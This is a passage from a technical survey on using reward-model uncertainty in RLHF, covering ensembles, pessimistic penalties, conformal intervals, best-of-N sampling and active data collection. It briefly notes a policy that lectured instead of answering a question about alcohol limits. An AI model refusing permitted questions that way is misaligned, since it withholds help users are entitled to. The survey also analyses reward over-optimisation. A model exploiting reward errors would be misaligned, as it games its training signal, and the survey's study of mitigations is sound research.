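The same compute could be used for a single larger reward model. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies takes less compute than pretraining a larger model, which is true if no larger model exists. When one is already available, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest using it. Five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did slightly worse than one 3-billion-parameter model in all four columns of the table when the five shared the same pretraining. When each was pretrained differently, they were clearly ahead in two columns and marginally behind in the other two. A single 770-million-parameter model beat five differently pretrained 220-million-parameter models on every measure, by 79.2% to 72.1% for best-of-64 summaries. Some of these gaps are small, and the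 judge may have been biased towards the models closest to it in size.

The two approaches also work together, since five 3-billion-parameter models beat a single one in every column. An ensemble therefore makes most sense for a developer who already uses the largest reward model available. Pretraining that model five times would be prohibitively expensive, but open-weight models from different developers already differ in their pretraining. Averaging these models' scores works once the scores are on a common scale, but averaging their weights does not.

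## Can one reward model's uncertainty be used to restrain the policy?

A developer can restrain the policy with uncertainty estimates from a single reward model, and in published tests this has usually given better or more consistent policies than ordinary PPO. The tests are small, though, and no policy in the experiments below had more than 7 billion parameters. Researchers at the large Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Xiaohongshu worked on three of the four methods in this section, but their papers don't describe using them to train a released model.

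### The worst reward for the whole policy

Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed to the last layer of a neural reward model, treating the network's features as fixed. The baseline is a set of reference answers, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. AdvPO maximises the policy's lowest plausible lead over them, minus the usual KL penalty. Let g be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the reference answers, and let b be the width of the confidence set. The worst weights in the set are

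η̂ − b H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g),

where H is a matrix like the one behind the last-layer variance. PPO can therefore run almost as before, with rewards that the worst weights supply and that change as the policy moves.

In the earlier example, 400 comparisons test the weight for completeness, only five test the weight for tables, and both estimates are 1. If the policy's answers are 0.5 units more complete than the reference answers and have 1 more unit of tables, the worst weights with b = 2 are 0.98 for completeness and −0.41 for tables. Making answers more complete still raises the policy's reward, but adding more tables now lowers it.

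Penalising each answer separately, as the mean-minus-variance rule does, can be much harsher than AdvPO's penalty, which depends on the average difference g. Suppose half of the policy's answers have 1 unit more of tables than the reference answers, half have 1 unit less, and they are otherwise alike. An error in the weight for tables overrates one half and underrates the other by the same amount. Since g is zero, AdvPO subtracts nothing, whereas a per-answer penalty of b standard deviations subtracts 1.41 from every answer's reward.

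Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never the more pessimistic of the two, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length of the vectors. But less pessimism is not always better. If tables improve answers about statistics and harm condolence letters, a single weight for tables is wrong for both, and the errors may not cancel out.

To test AdvPO, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models and policies on human preferences about chat answers and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers in both orders. If it called a tie or changed its verdict with the order, three people voted instead. These are AdvPO's wins and losses on 200 chat prompts and 100 Reddit posts, with ties making up the rest:

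| Opponent | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| Same uncertainty, penalty per answer | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Three 3B reward models, penalty per answer | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

On summaries, much of the gain seems to come from the reference answers. When PPO also subtracted their reward, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. This is odd, because subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prompt shouldn't change the best policy for a fixed reward. Perhaps the subtraction made training more stable. The remaining lead, 55 to 39 on 100 posts, could also be chance, although the chat result makes that less likely.

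The table gives little support to the argument about pessimism. AdvPO beat the per-answer penalty on both tasks, but only AdvPO used reference answers. On summaries, AdvPO without reference answers lost to the full method by about as much as plain PPO did.

The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest estimated reward on validation prompts, which can easily select an over-optimised policy. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty had stopped rising.

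A separate experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model tested over-optimisation more directly. The researchers reversed 30% of the training labels and removed the KL penalty. PPO's gold reward rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high. The AdvPO policy also remained close to its starting point.

The uncertainty in AdvPO is epistemic, since it concerns weights that more comparisons would help estimate more precisely, but its size is still set by trial and error. The researchers tried four values of b² and chose one based on validation reward and whether the uncertainty levelled off. They warn that a large b harms the policy by making it too cautious, but they don't report how much worse it gets.

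### Moving less where the variance is high

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward alone and put the uncertainty into the limit on how far the policy may move. For a single prompt, their constraint is

Σ s²(y) [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over answers and s²(y) is the variance of r̂(y). Changing the probability of an answer with a noisy score uses up more of the allowance ε.

For example, suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and start with equal probabilities. The error in the estimated reward has a standard deviation of 3 for the first answer and 0.5 for the other two. Under an unweighted constraint, a small policy update makes the policy worse whenever the first answer's estimate exceeds the third's, which happens 26% of the time. Weighting the constraint by variance makes the outcome depend mostly on the two precise estimates and reduces the risk to 7%.

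Banerjee and colleagues prove that the weighted constraint never has the higher risk if the errors are normal and independent and their variances are known. However, their proof allows probabilities that are negative or don't sum to 1. The proof can be repaired to make the probabilities sum to 1, but because it allows negative ones, it covers only small changes to the policy. Errors in a real reward model are also far from independent, since answers share features.

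The weighted policy is safer, but it gains less than the unweighted one when the estimates happen to be good. The proof shrinks the allowance so that the weighted policy never has more room to move than the unweighted one. If all three estimates in the example were exactly right, the weighted policy would gain only about half as much as the unweighted one.

For language models, the researchers replace the squared constraint with a weighted version of the KL penalty,

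β E[s²(x, y) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))],

which is easy to add to PPO. The change matters more than it seems to, because this average can be negative. Suppose two answers have the same estimated reward and the same starting probability, but variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the best policy under this penalty gives the more precisely scored answer 74%, although there is no sign that it's better.

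The published formula for the optimal policy, π_ref exp(r̂/(βs²)) up to a constant, is also not quite right, because it omits a term that differs between answers when their variances differ. Without that term, the formula gives more weight to the precise answer if both rewards are 2 and to the noisy one if both are −2, even though comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

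In the main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty for each set-up. One set-up used GPT-2 as the policy and estimated the variance from ten scoring layers on a shared network, which form a small ensemble within one full reward model. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The penalty reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5%. The true reward averaged 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 with ordinary PPO. That difference was not significant, so the extra caution did not visibly lower the average reward.

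The other six set-ups paired Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B with a language model that gave each text a range of scores out of 100 for aesthetic value. The scoring model was instructed to give a wider range where people would disagree more. The risk fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the case with the highest remaining risk. Here the uncertainty is aleatoric because it represents differences in taste, whereas the GPT-2 experiment measured variation between training runs. The midpoint of each range served as the true reward, so the result was not checked against anything independent of the scoring model.

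If the 80 averages in each set-up were roughly normally distributed, the published risks and spreads imply that these policies improved only slightly, by at most about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale.

Part of the effect could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the weighted penalty was often much stronger overall, as well as stronger on uncertain answers. Ordinary PPO multiplied the log-ratio by 1, while the new method multiplied it by the variance, which is 33 for a range 20 points wide. A baseline with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would separate the two effects.

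Two other results do suggest that it matters to weight the constraint by each score's uncertainty. In Banerjee and Gopalan's simulation with 1,000 answers, the weights cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 when the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from 70 to 100. With Qwen, narrowing the scoring scale from 100 points to 10 also shrank the weighted method's advantage. If every score is equally noisy, the weighted constraint differs from the ordinary one only by a constant factor.

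### A reward model that outputs a distribution

A reward model can also learn a spread for each answer directly from the comparisons. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the network two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treat the reward as normally distributed. The probability of preferring one answer to another becomes the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

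P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ − μ′ and variance s² + s′².

Training maximises this likelihood using random draws of z. Widening the distributions lowers the likelihood when their means rank a pair correctly but raises it when they rank the pair wrongly. The model therefore learns wide distributions where the labels often disagree with the ranking given by its means.

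The predicted spread mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Nothing in the likelihood makes it grow for kinds of answer missing from the data. The spread is also hard to estimate from comparisons, since a reward gap of 2 with a total variance of 7.6 gives almost the same preference probability, 73%, as a gap of 1 with no variance. Telling these two cases apart requires comparisons with other answers, but in most datasets an answer appears in only a few pairs.

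Sun and colleagues don't subtract the spread itself. They measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and use the average overlap u:

effective reward = μ − λu.

They reason that a wide distribution far from all the others still leaves little doubt about the ranking. But an answer that exploits an error in the reward model is also likely to score far above the others. Suppose ordinary answers all have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and an overrated answer has a mean of 6 and a spread of 3. At λ = 10, the value in the main experiment, the ordinary answers lose 10 points and the overrated one loses only 3.1, so the penalty increases its lead from 6 to 12.9. This advantage shrinks once the policy gives many such answers, because they then overlap with one another.

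The tests of the uncertainty estimate have a related weakness. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell again, as it should for label noise. A five-model ensemble did not show this pattern. The overlap was also higher for mathematics, legal questions and Chinese and Japanese text than for ordinary chat, which the researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty. But they measured overlap between answers within each dataset, so the overlap would also be high if those answers were similar in quality.

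The policy results are more encouraging. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy 3 billion, and GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate started at 14.6% and peaked as follows:

| Reward used in PPO | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
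| Five models, variance rule | 47.8% | 896 |
| Probabilistic model with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The new method had the highest peak and reached it last. With λ = 0, it performed much like the ordinary reward model, so the penalty, and not just the new likelihood, seems to have helped. Subtracting s instead of the overlap worked less well.

Some of the difference was visible in the answers. When asked how much alcohol one can drink per day, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model lectured on why the question was inappropriate, while the other policy discussed drinking limits. Caution about the reward therefore doesn't have to make the answers more cautious. But with too much of this caution, at λ = 50, training never settled on a useful strategy.

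The overlap penalty can favour outliers, so it is hard to tell why it worked. It may have helped partly by reshaping the reward to widen the gaps between scores. Repeating the experiment with overlap calculated from the same fixed spread for every answer would help to test this.

### An interval with a guarantee

None of the methods described so far guarantees that its uncertainty estimates are the right size. Conformal prediction does, without assuming that the reward model is correct. The developer sets aside some rated answers, measures how much the model's intervals must widen to include their ratings, and then widens new intervals by enough to have covered, for example, 90% of those ratings.

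With 999 held-out answers, the method sorts the required stretches and takes the 900th smallest. If a new answer comes from the same distribution, its required stretch is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ordering. The interval therefore contains the new answer's rating at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, although a bad model's intervals will be wide.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine this with quantile regression. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating an answer might receive. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the output up to the level that 90% of ratings fall below. The median serves as the reward, and the interval is the shortest run of neighbouring quantiles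 that satisfies the conformal rule.

The method needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its intervals cover an individual rating rather than the average, so they include aleatoric uncertainty. If half of all raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the interval stays wide even when the average is known precisely.

### Does the guarantee survive training?

The guarantee holds only while the policy's answers resemble the held-out ones, and training changes the policy's answers. In the earlier example, 95% of answers were familiar and 5% were unfamiliar. If the intervals contain the true rating for 94.7% of the familiar answers and none of the unfamiliar ones, overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies the guarantee. After best-of-1,000 selection, 97% of the chosen answers are unfamiliar, so coverage could drop to about 3%.

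Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual answer as the held-out set grows, provided the learned quantiles approach the true ones. But "nearly every" refers to answers drawn from the original distribution. The theorem allows a small set of exceptions, and nothing prevents an optimised policy from concentrating on them. The researchers acknowledge that a severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable, and suggest recalibrating during training as future work.

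One established remedy is to weight the held-out answers by how much more likely the policy has made them. The paper includes such a method among its baselines, but tests it on ordinary held-out data, where there is no such shift to correct. In RLHF, a few answers with enormous weights would determine the interval, which is also the problem with reweighting old comparisons. New ratings of the current policy's answers would restore the guarantee until the policy changed again.

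### Reweighting the updates in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and trains on how each one compares with the rest. An answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (r̂ᵢ − m) / v,

where m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Positive advantages make an answer more likely and negative ones make it less likely.

One wrong score can distort the advantages of the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good, concise one scores 8. The group mean is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

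Their remedy converts the width of each interval into a noise variance kᵢ. Subtracting the average noise from the group's variance v² leaves an estimate of the real variation in quality, q². The new advantage is

Ãᵢ = [q² / (q² + kᵢ)] · (r̂ᵢ − m)/q.

The first factor is the same kind of shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend, and it approaches zero for very uncertain answers. But the mean m is still the unweighted average of all the scores, including the wrong one, so the good answer stays below it and its advantage stays negative. Weighting the mean as well would be an obvious improvement.

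The formula can also nearly stop learning from a whole group because one score is uncertain. Suppose the 90% intervals in this example are 4 points wide for the three ordinary answers and 30 points wide for the padded one. The average noise then exceeds the group's variance, so q² falls to a tiny constant that the method adds for numerical stability, and every advantage in the group becomes almost zero.

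Part of the problem is a missing factor of 2. A normal 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the method divides the width by 1.645, which makes each noise variance four times too large. With the correct conversion, the padded answer's advantage would fall from 1.66 to about 0.49, while the good answer's would go from −0.15 to about −0.20.

Nobody has yet measured what this does to a policy. The experiments only tested how well the model predicts ratings on three existing datasets, without training a policy or judging new answers, although the abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment. The results do suggest that scores with narrower intervals are more reliable. On the half of the HelpSteer test answers with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. A baseline without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on randomly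 chosen answers. The best competing uncertainty methods reached 53%, so the conformal intervals were at most slightly better at identifying reliable scores.

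## How should an uncertain reward be used to choose among sampled answers?

Best-of-N sampling involves no training, but it is still a form of policy optimisation, and N sets its strength. If the reference policy's possible answers to a prompt are ranked by r̂, choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u (from 0 to 1) by N·u^(N − 1). Averaging the log of this factor over the chosen answers gives the earlier formula for the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Ties between scores can only lower the divergence, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites the formula as an upper bound. The formula gives the same value for an excellent reward model as for a useless one, so it can't show whether selection improves the answers.

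### What a larger N can cost

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference policy's answers to a prompt, let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let C(π\*) be the coverage coefficient of a policy π\* that we would like to match. Once N is somewhat larger than C(π\*), best-of-N loses at most about

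R · C(π\*) · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

in true reward relative to π\*, up to constant factors. The part that shrinks with N is the risk of not finding a good enough answer. The part that grows comes from the multiplier above, which never exceeds N. If no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most Nε².

The growing part of the bound reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose one answer in 400 has a true reward of 0.25 and a score of 0.65, and all the others have a true reward and a score of 0.6. The root-mean-square error is only 0.02, but best-of-400 picks an overrated answer 63% of the time, and best-of-4,000 almost always does.

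With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and C(π\*) = 10, the bound is lowest at roughly N = 440, where it is about 0.31. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below ¼ε√C(π\*), and that another method comes within a constant factor of this. Here ε√C(π\*) is about 0.03. Best-of-N falls short because the same N determines both how likely it is to find a good answer and how much damage errors can do.

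The gap mostly disappears for questions with a right answer. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time, a policy that gives only correct answers makes each of them 20 times as likely. When the increase in probability is capped like this for every answer, a well-chosen N achieves the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Pessimistic sampling

The method that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two jobs. It applies the chi-squared penalty behind χPO at the moment of choosing, so β here is the weight of that penalty:

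1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, r̂ − c) over the sample equals β.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, r̂ − c)/β, which is how many times as likely it should become.
4. Go through the answers in the order drawn, accept each with probability wβ/(R − c), and return the first one accepted.

If none is accepted, the theoretical version returns one more random draw, and the version in the experiments falls back on best-of-N.

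For five answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, setting β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.63 and target probabilities of 53%, 33% and 13% for the top three answers and zero for the rest. At β = 0.02 all the probability goes to the top answer, and at β = 0.4 even the lowest-scoring answer has a probability of 3%.

No answer can become more than about R/β times as likely, however large N is. In the example with one overrated answer in 400, β = 0.1 raises the chance of choosing an overrated answer from 0.25% to 0.37%, and further sampling does not raise it any more. The loss relative to π\* is at most about

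ε√C(π\*) + βC(π\*) + ε²/β,

which is of the same order as the lower limit if β = ε/√C(π\*). The developer doesn't know either quantity. The method also needs a large sample, about 3,300 answers in the example with ε = 0.01. But a KL penalty would need far more, because simulating the KL-penalised policy in this way takes at least e^(R/β) samples.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), with four reward models. These are the changes in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single random answer, using up to 8,192 samples:

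| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma, 2B | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama, 3B | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism prevented poor results with the weakest reward model but limited how well the strongest one could do. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N did about as well as pessimism, as the theory predicts for questions with a right answer.

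Sriraman and Block (2026) replied to the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that a method should be judged by how often its answers win, because comparisons show which answer is better more reliably than they show how much better it is. Missing a rare, superb answer can greatly reduce the reward but hardly changes the win rate. By this standard, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be much worse.

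Too large an N still does harm in best-of-N sampling, since the bound on the lost win rate grows with the product of N and the share of random pairs that r̂ ranks wrongly. One remedy is to return a random answer from the top 1/M of the sample, as ranked by r̂. According to that ranking, an answer chosen with M = 10 beats a random one 95% of the time, the same as best-of-19. Drawing more samples doesn't increase the optimisation pressure, but the developer still has to choose M.

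### When smoothing beats the maximum

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers, but returns answer i with probability

exp(r̂ᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(r̂ⱼ/β).

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and when β is very large, it picks an answer at random. With unlimited samples, it becomes the KL-penalised policy from the first section, so β has its usual meaning. Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most log[N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−R/β))], which never exceeds R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, it stays below 2 nats however many answers the developer samples.

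They also bound the true reward lost relative to the best possible answer. For unlimited samples the bounds are

best-of-N: e_max · K

soft best-of-N: e_β · K + β log C.

Here e_max is the reward model's largest error on any answer, and e_β is an average error that counts large errors more heavily as β gets smaller. C is one divided by the chance that the reference policy gives a truly best answer. K is √C plus the same quantity for the answers that r̂ scores highest. Smoothing has the lower bound when

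(e_max − e_β) · K > β log C.

(The published condition uses squared errors instead of the errors themselves, which does not follow from the two bounds.) Smoothing should therefore help most when a few answers have much larger errors than the rest. If r̂ is exactly right, choosing the maximum has the smaller of the two bounds.

This compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, and the bounds are weak. If the reference policy gives each kind of top answer 1% of the time, then K is 20. The bound for best-of-N then exceeds the whole range of the reward unless the largest error is below a twentieth of that range. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a language model as judge, Aminian and colleagues found that best-of-N got worse at large N with a weak reward model, and that smoothing reduced the decline.

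### A high score with a wide interval

Pessimistic sampling and soft best-of-N never give a lower-scoring answer a better chance than a higher-scoring one. They can't take into account that one score is better supported than another. Suppose three answers have these scores and standard errors:

| Answer | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Soft best-of-N, β = 0.5 | Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.5 |
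|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.65 to 5.35 | 67% | 63% |
| B | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.01 to 3.19 | 30% | 37% |
| C | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.91 to 2.09 | 3% | 0% |

Best-of-N returns A, and both softer rules also favour it. Choosing the answer with the highest lower limit returns B, and would for any limit more than 0.44 standard errors below the score.

Whether B is the right choice depends on what we knew beforehand. If every true reward had been equally plausible, A would have a 63% chance of being better, and picking B would lower the expected reward by 0.4. But if the policy's answers have true rewards with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Smith and Winkler's correction reduces A's expected reward to 1.8 and B's to 2.5. The lower limit correctly picks B in this second case without using the prior, though a strict enough limit would choose a mediocre answer just because its score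 is precise.

### Results with lower limits

Liu and colleagues use their confidence intervals for PRISM in this way. They prove that the loss relative to the best answer in the sample shrinks like 1/√n, at a rate that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best answers. The proof requires a confidence region for all the weights at once. With 2,048 weights, a 95% region extends about 46 standard errors in each direction, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary 95% interval for each score.

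In their test, Mistral-7B generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and another 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward:

| N | Highest score | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower limit did better at every N, by between 0.7% and 2.2%. The researchers also added it to three other variants of best-of-N, and it did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons overall, but they give no standard errors. It barely reduced over-optimisation, since both columns fall by about 50 between N = 40 and N = 128. Reducing N from 128 to 40 would therefore have gained about ten times as much as using the limits. A variant that favours answers close to the reference policy's other answers reached 387 at N = 20 without any limits.

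The gain may be small because the intervals hardly differ in width. If most of the error is common to all answers, as the published PRISM intervals suggest, using the lower limit subtracts a similar amount from every reward and barely changes the ranking. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 to the three answers above would cut B's lead over A in the lower limit from 1.4 to 0.2. Calculating limits on the difference in reward between each answer and a typical answer to the same prompt would remove the shared error.

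A different measure of uncertainty had a much larger effect. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's prediction error is large for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires prompts but no labels. With the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model, this method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. Plain best-of-N had peaked at 79.3%.

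But the prediction error measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong its score is. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty demoted a wrong answer that had also ignored the required format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model alone reached 1.7% at N = 512, and combining it with the penalty reached 11.0%. Choosing the most typical answer without the reward model reached 22.1%, so when r̂ is that bad, even using it cautiously does harm.

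### What each remedy must know

The earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar answers allows a direct comparison. In it, 95% of answers have a scoring error of 0.5, and the other 5% are worse on average and have an error of 3. The table gives the average true reward of the chosen answer, with each rule's setting chosen to suit the example:

| Rule | What the developer must know | True reward |
|---|---|---|
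| Highest score of 1,000 | Nothing | −0.2 |
| Highest score of 30 | The N at which true reward peaks | 1.3 |
| Soft best-of-1,000, β = 1.3 | How far to trust score differences | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic sampling from 1,000, β = 0.1 | Typical error and coverage | 1.2 |
| Random choice from the top 40 of 1,000 | How far up the ranking to trust r̂ | 1.5 |
| Highest 95% lower limit of 1,000 | The error of every score | 2.7 |

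Soft best-of-N does poorly here because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. An unfamiliar answer that scores 6 gets about 100 times the weight of an average familiar one. Making β large enough to prevent this would also make mediocre answers more likely to be chosen.

Choosing by the lower limit does best by a wide margin, but only if the error estimates are accurate. If the developer estimated the error for the unfamiliar answers as 1.5 when it was really 3, the rule would choose one of them about 60% of the time, and the average true reward would fall to about 1.0. That is worse than best-of-30, which uses no uncertainty estimates.

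A developer can find a good N by having people judge the answers chosen at a few values of N, without knowing why the reward model fails. The same method can set β or M. It gives one setting for all prompts, although the best N may differ from prompt to prompt. Lower limits can adapt to each answer, but they depend on accurate error estimates for unusual answers, where those estimates are hardest to check. It therefore seems sensible to tune N first and add lower limits only if people prefer the answers chosen with them.

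## Which new comparisons reduce the uncertainty that matters?

Suppose one answer has a known reward of 1, and another has an estimated reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. With a fixed dataset, a cautious policy gives the first answer. If the developer can still collect comparisons, it is more useful to ask people about the second. If those comparisons revealed its reward exactly, the policy could give whichever answer was better, and its average reward would be 1.31. Asking about an uncertain answer that turns out to be bad uses up a few comparisons, but finding a good one improves the policy from then on. So although pessimism suits a fixed dataset, a developer collecting new data does better with optimism, which means favouring answers whose reward might plausibly be high in order to learn about them.

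### Choosing between two pairs

In the linear model, the matrix H accumulates the information from all the comparisons, and the volume of the confidence set for the weights is proportional to 1/√(det H). The D-optimal design rule therefore picks the comparisons that maximise log det H. One more comparison, between answers whose features differ by v, multiplies the determinant by

1 + σ(1 − σ) vᵀH⁻¹v,

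where σ is the estimated chance that the first answer wins. The last part, vᵀH⁻¹v, is the variance of the estimated reward difference. A simpler rule picks the pair with the largest variance and ignores the factor σ(1 − σ), the Fisher information at the estimated gap.

The two rules can disagree. In the earlier example with features for completeness and tables, H is diagonal with entries 81 and 2, and both estimated weights are 1. Answer A has features (2, 0) and B has (0, 2). Let D have features (1, 3), and let E have neither feature. The developer can afford one comparison:

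| Pair | Estimated gap | Variance of the gap | Determinant grows by | Variance of the win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2.05 | 51% | 0.07 |
| D and E | 4 | 4.51 | 8% | 0.02 |

The variance rule picks D and E. But D already has an estimated 98% chance of beating E, so the label will probably reveal little. The D-optimal rule therefore picks A and B, as does a third rule, infomax, which selects the pair with the most uncertain win probability rather than the most uncertain reward difference.

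All three rules would have avoided the problem in the four-answer example, where one pair was compared thousands of times and another only once. After that one unlucky label, each rule would have selected the less-compared pair for another comparison.

The developer may also be able to choose the rater. In the earlier model of raters with different reliabilities s, one label carries s²σ(1 − σ) units of information about the gap. The more reliable rater is the better choice for an evenly matched pair like A and B. For D and E, though, a rater with s = 0.5 provides about 50% more information than one with s = 1, because a rater who sometimes picks the worse answer reveals more about the size of a large gap. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the pair and the rater together. They also warn that optimal design often relies on a local approximation to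 the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

### Uncertainty about good answers

A rule that reduces error everywhere can use most of its labels on answers that the policy will never give. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, with estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.3 and 1.8 ± 0.8, and two poor ones, each at −2 ± 1.5. The ± values are standard deviations, and the errors are independent. All three rules above would compare the two poor answers, even though improving the policy requires finding out which of the good ones is better.

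The linear model shows when a comparison helps with that question. Let g be the feature difference between two answers that the policy might choose. A comparison with feature difference v reduces the variance of the gap along g by

σ(1 − σ)(gᵀH⁻¹v)² / [1 + σ(1 − σ)vᵀH⁻¹v].

If errors in the two gaps are uncorrelated, the numerator is zero and the comparison doesn't help, however uncertain v is. Comparing two poor answers can still reduce the reward model's uncertainty about the good ones if the errors are correlated.

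Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the answers that might be best. It draws one member of an ensemble at random and takes the answer that member scores highest. It then draws other members until one gives a different answer the highest score, and people compare the two answers. In the example, they would almost always compare the two good answers.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested these rules with simulated labels. Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 answers to each prompt, and each rule selected two of them. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro supplied the preference label, sampled from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner's reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on frozen features, updated after every 32 labels. The researchers then used it to select the best of 100 answers to each of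 2,048 new prompts.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that random sampling of pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept collecting labels on answers that didn't help improve the policy. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high estimated rewards, also needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling.

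One prompt shows how the uncertainty helped. The simulator preferred one of two answers 57.5% of the time, but the reward model favoured the other answer at some point under both double Thompson sampling and the rule without uncertainty. Under double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's interval still allowed for either answer to be better, and its estimate later recovered. The estimate did not recover under the rule without uncertainty.

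All the win rates eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model. Each model also trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons, which may have contributed.

### When the comparisons train the policy directly

Rules that work for a reward model can do badly when the comparisons go straight into DPO. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open-weight models answer the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset. Each rule picked two answers per prompt, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used each resulting dataset in two separate ways, to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and to train a reward model. These are the gains over the starting model:

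| How the rule picks two answers | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best by one random draw, worst by another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible win probability | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

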